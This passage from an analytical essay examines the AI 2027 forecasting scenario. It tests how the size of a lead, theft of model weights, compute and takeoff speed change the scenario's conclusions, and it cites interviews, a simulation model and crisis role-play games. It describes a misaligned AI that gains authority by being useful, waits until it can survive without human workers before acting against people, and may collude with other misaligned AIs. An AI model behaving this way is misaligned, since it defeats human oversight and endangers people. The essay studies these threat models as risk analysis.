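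The extra time would help both attackers and defenders. Dean allows a year to reach security level 5, which is longer than the original takeoff but well within 45 months. Attackers would have time for fifteen consecutive thefts of three months each. Each country's initial share of compute would also matter less than how fast it could build chip factories and power plants.

Takeoff could be slower still. According to Astral Codex Ten, skeptics expect a shortage of compute to hold back AI research, and slow factory construction and regulation to hold back automation of the economy. Together these limits could spread takeoff over decades, in which case a lead of a few months would matter very little. AI 2027 rejects the compute limit, arguing that smarter researchers can use compute more efficiently.

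### The results together

| Changed assumption | Competition prevents a pause | Security must come first | Compute decides who wins | A misaligned leader ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | Weaker for China, still true for close American rivals | Still true, with more to lose | Weaker, because the longer lead also counts | No change |
| Repeated theft | Stronger, unless China depends on stolen models | Much stronger | Stronger | Little change |
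| Undetected theft | A pause is easier to start but more dangerous | Stronger, especially for detection | Little change | Little change |
| Strong distillation | Can hold without theft | True, but protecting weights isn't enough | Weaker while the best models are on sale | No change |
| Closer domestic rivals | Holds without China | Stronger, with more targets to protect | True, but the government can change who has it | Weaker if a rival has an aligned model |
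| Equal compute | Stronger | Much stronger | No longer true | No change |
| Takeoff five times slower | Probably weaker | Still true, with more time for both sides | Depends on who can build more | Little change, but more time to find the problem |

The first conclusion holds in most rows, but for different reasons. It would fail most clearly if China had stolen nothing and the American companies were either far apart or had to stop together. The second holds in every row, though in some a company would have to protect more than its weights. The third is the easiest to overturn, because a change in who owns the chips would be enough.

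### Why the lead hardly changes the last conclusion

The last column barely changes because the misaligned AI in the race ending doesn't need a stolen model or a close rival to succeed. Agent-4 stays inside OpenBrain because that is where the chips are, and people give its successor more and more authority because it is so useful. Lifland told AXRP that the authors put the point of no return at about the end of 2027, more than two years before the AIs act against people. The AIs wait to be sure they can survive without human workers, and they lose little by waiting.

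Without the fear of China, Agent-5 would need other arguments for being given more freedom, but it could point to profits, medical advances or competition from other American companies.

The lead has its main effect earlier, when people still have a chance to discover the misalignment and correct it. The risk has two parts:

chance of disaster = chance that people hand power to a misaligned AI × chance of disaster if they do

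Suppose the second part is 80 percent. If a longer pause reduced the first part from 50 to 30 percent, the total risk would fall from 40 to 24 percent. The lead could therefore matter a great deal even if it made no difference to what a misaligned AI does once it has power.

A close rival with an aligned model, like Elara-3 in Veld's story, is the main exception. Having a close rival helps only if companies don't all make the same mistake. Lifland said he was quite uncertain how closely one company's success at alignment would be linked to another's. He thought the leading AIs could probably cooperate if they were all misaligned, depending on how similar their goals were.

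"Disaster" can also mean either loss of human control or human extinction. Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at less than 50 percent, and said many of the authors were close to 50 percent when they wrote the scenario. He doubted it mainly because keeping people alive would require very little of such an AI. The scenario gives stronger reasons to expect loss of control than extinction.

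The assumption that AIs will be misaligned has the least analysis behind it. AI 2027 has a supplement on what goals AIs might develop, but no forecast of how likely alignment is to succeed. Lifland said the team had mostly kept the view it started with, and that he was "generally confused" about the odds. He has since worked on a very simple model in which the chance of success depends on how much compute a company devotes to alignment and how good its leaders' decisions are. He thinks the model still leaves out the hard part, because nobody knows how much a given safety measure changes an AI's goals.

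### What the authors and their critics have tested

The most detailed formal work is AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation that predicts when AI will automate coding and how long superintelligence will take after that. Users can change its assumptions, and the team runs it many times with different values to see the range of results. Lifland's version gave a 26 percent chance that AI would get from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43 percent chance of under three years. He raised these to 30 and 60 percent to allow for things the model leaves out, such as faster chip production.

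In a simplified model that Lifland described on AXRP, the speed of takeoff depends largely on two numbers, m and β. Each tenfold gain in software efficiency multiplies a developer's research effort by 10^m, because better AI chooses better experiments, but the next tenfold gain takes 10^β times as much accumulated research. If m is greater than β, progress keeps accelerating even without more chips.

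The model simulates one leading project and tests timelines and takeoff speed, but it doesn't show what happens when a rival steals that project's AI. You can work out a simple answer from the same two numbers. Suppose a thief gets the leader's AI and all its accumulated research, but can run only half as many experiments. The thief will then take twice as long to complete every stage, whatever m and β are. Six months after the theft, it will be where the leader was after three, so the leader will be three months ahead. If the leader stops then, the thief will need six months to catch up, which is what the standing-still rule gives for a three-month lead at half pace.

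In this version, takeoff speed changes how much the AI improves in the months the leader gains after a theft, but not how many months the leader gains. This assumes that both sides' compute stays the same and that the thief gets the accumulated research, which the weights alone wouldn't provide.

The takeoff estimates still help show how likely the fast scenarios are. In August 2026, Lifland's median for the time from automated coding to superintelligence was two years, almost three times as long as in AI 2027. Two months would be about 8 percent of that. But fast takeoffs are more common in the AI Futures Project's simulations when automation comes early. Only 17 percent of all runs accelerate at least as sharply as the median case of the older AI 2027 model, compared with 35 percent of those in which AI masters coding in 2027. In December 2025, Lifland's version of the model forecast that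 AI wouldn't master coding until the end of 2031. After METR's report on Anthropic in November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier and wrote that AI would probably be able to replace all of a company's human researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. If the newer forecast is right, a fast takeoff is more likely than the 17 percent suggests.

A story is a poor tool for testing one assumption at a time, because one change affects everything that follows. Lifland said that moving the events of AI 2027 by a year, or making takeoff twice as fast or slow, would have taken a lot of rewriting. The team kept a single dominant company in the scenario for the same reason. OpenAI had seemed to be ahead when they began in early 2024, but the race looked tighter by the time they were close to publishing.

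Veld's variation for the AI Futures Project changes the lead over China and adds an undetected theft. You can't separate the two effects in a single story, but this one shows that a longer lead wouldn't be enough to make a pause easy.

Role-playing exercises can test how people might react. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, a player describes a game that took AI 2027's speed of development as given and had about a dozen people play roles such as the American president and a rogue AI. Another player compared two of these games. In the first, a capable American government that feared AI led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, the AIs won easily even though China had a capable and worried government. China couldn't get a pause because it had little to offer an American side that was ahead and didn't want to stop.

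Who wanted to pause differed between these two games, and the results suggest the leader's willingness may matter more than the follower's. But two games are very weak evidence, and Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively in the second game, which began only about nine months before superintelligence. Measuring the effect of a lead or a theft would require many games that differed only in that one factor. That would be possible, since the organizers of an older AI race game have run it 43 times.

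Critics have tested other assumptions more informally. Harms doubted that the theft makes much difference to the story, and another reader asked what would happen if a war stopped OpenBrain's compute from growing. By the reader's estimate, OpenBrain would take until May 2030 to do as much computing as AI 2027 projects by March 2027. If it merged with its rivals right after the war, its compute would triple, and by May 2030 it would reach the level projected for October 2027. But OpenBrain would then have no merger left to make up for a slowdown when it had to decide what to do about a misaligned model.
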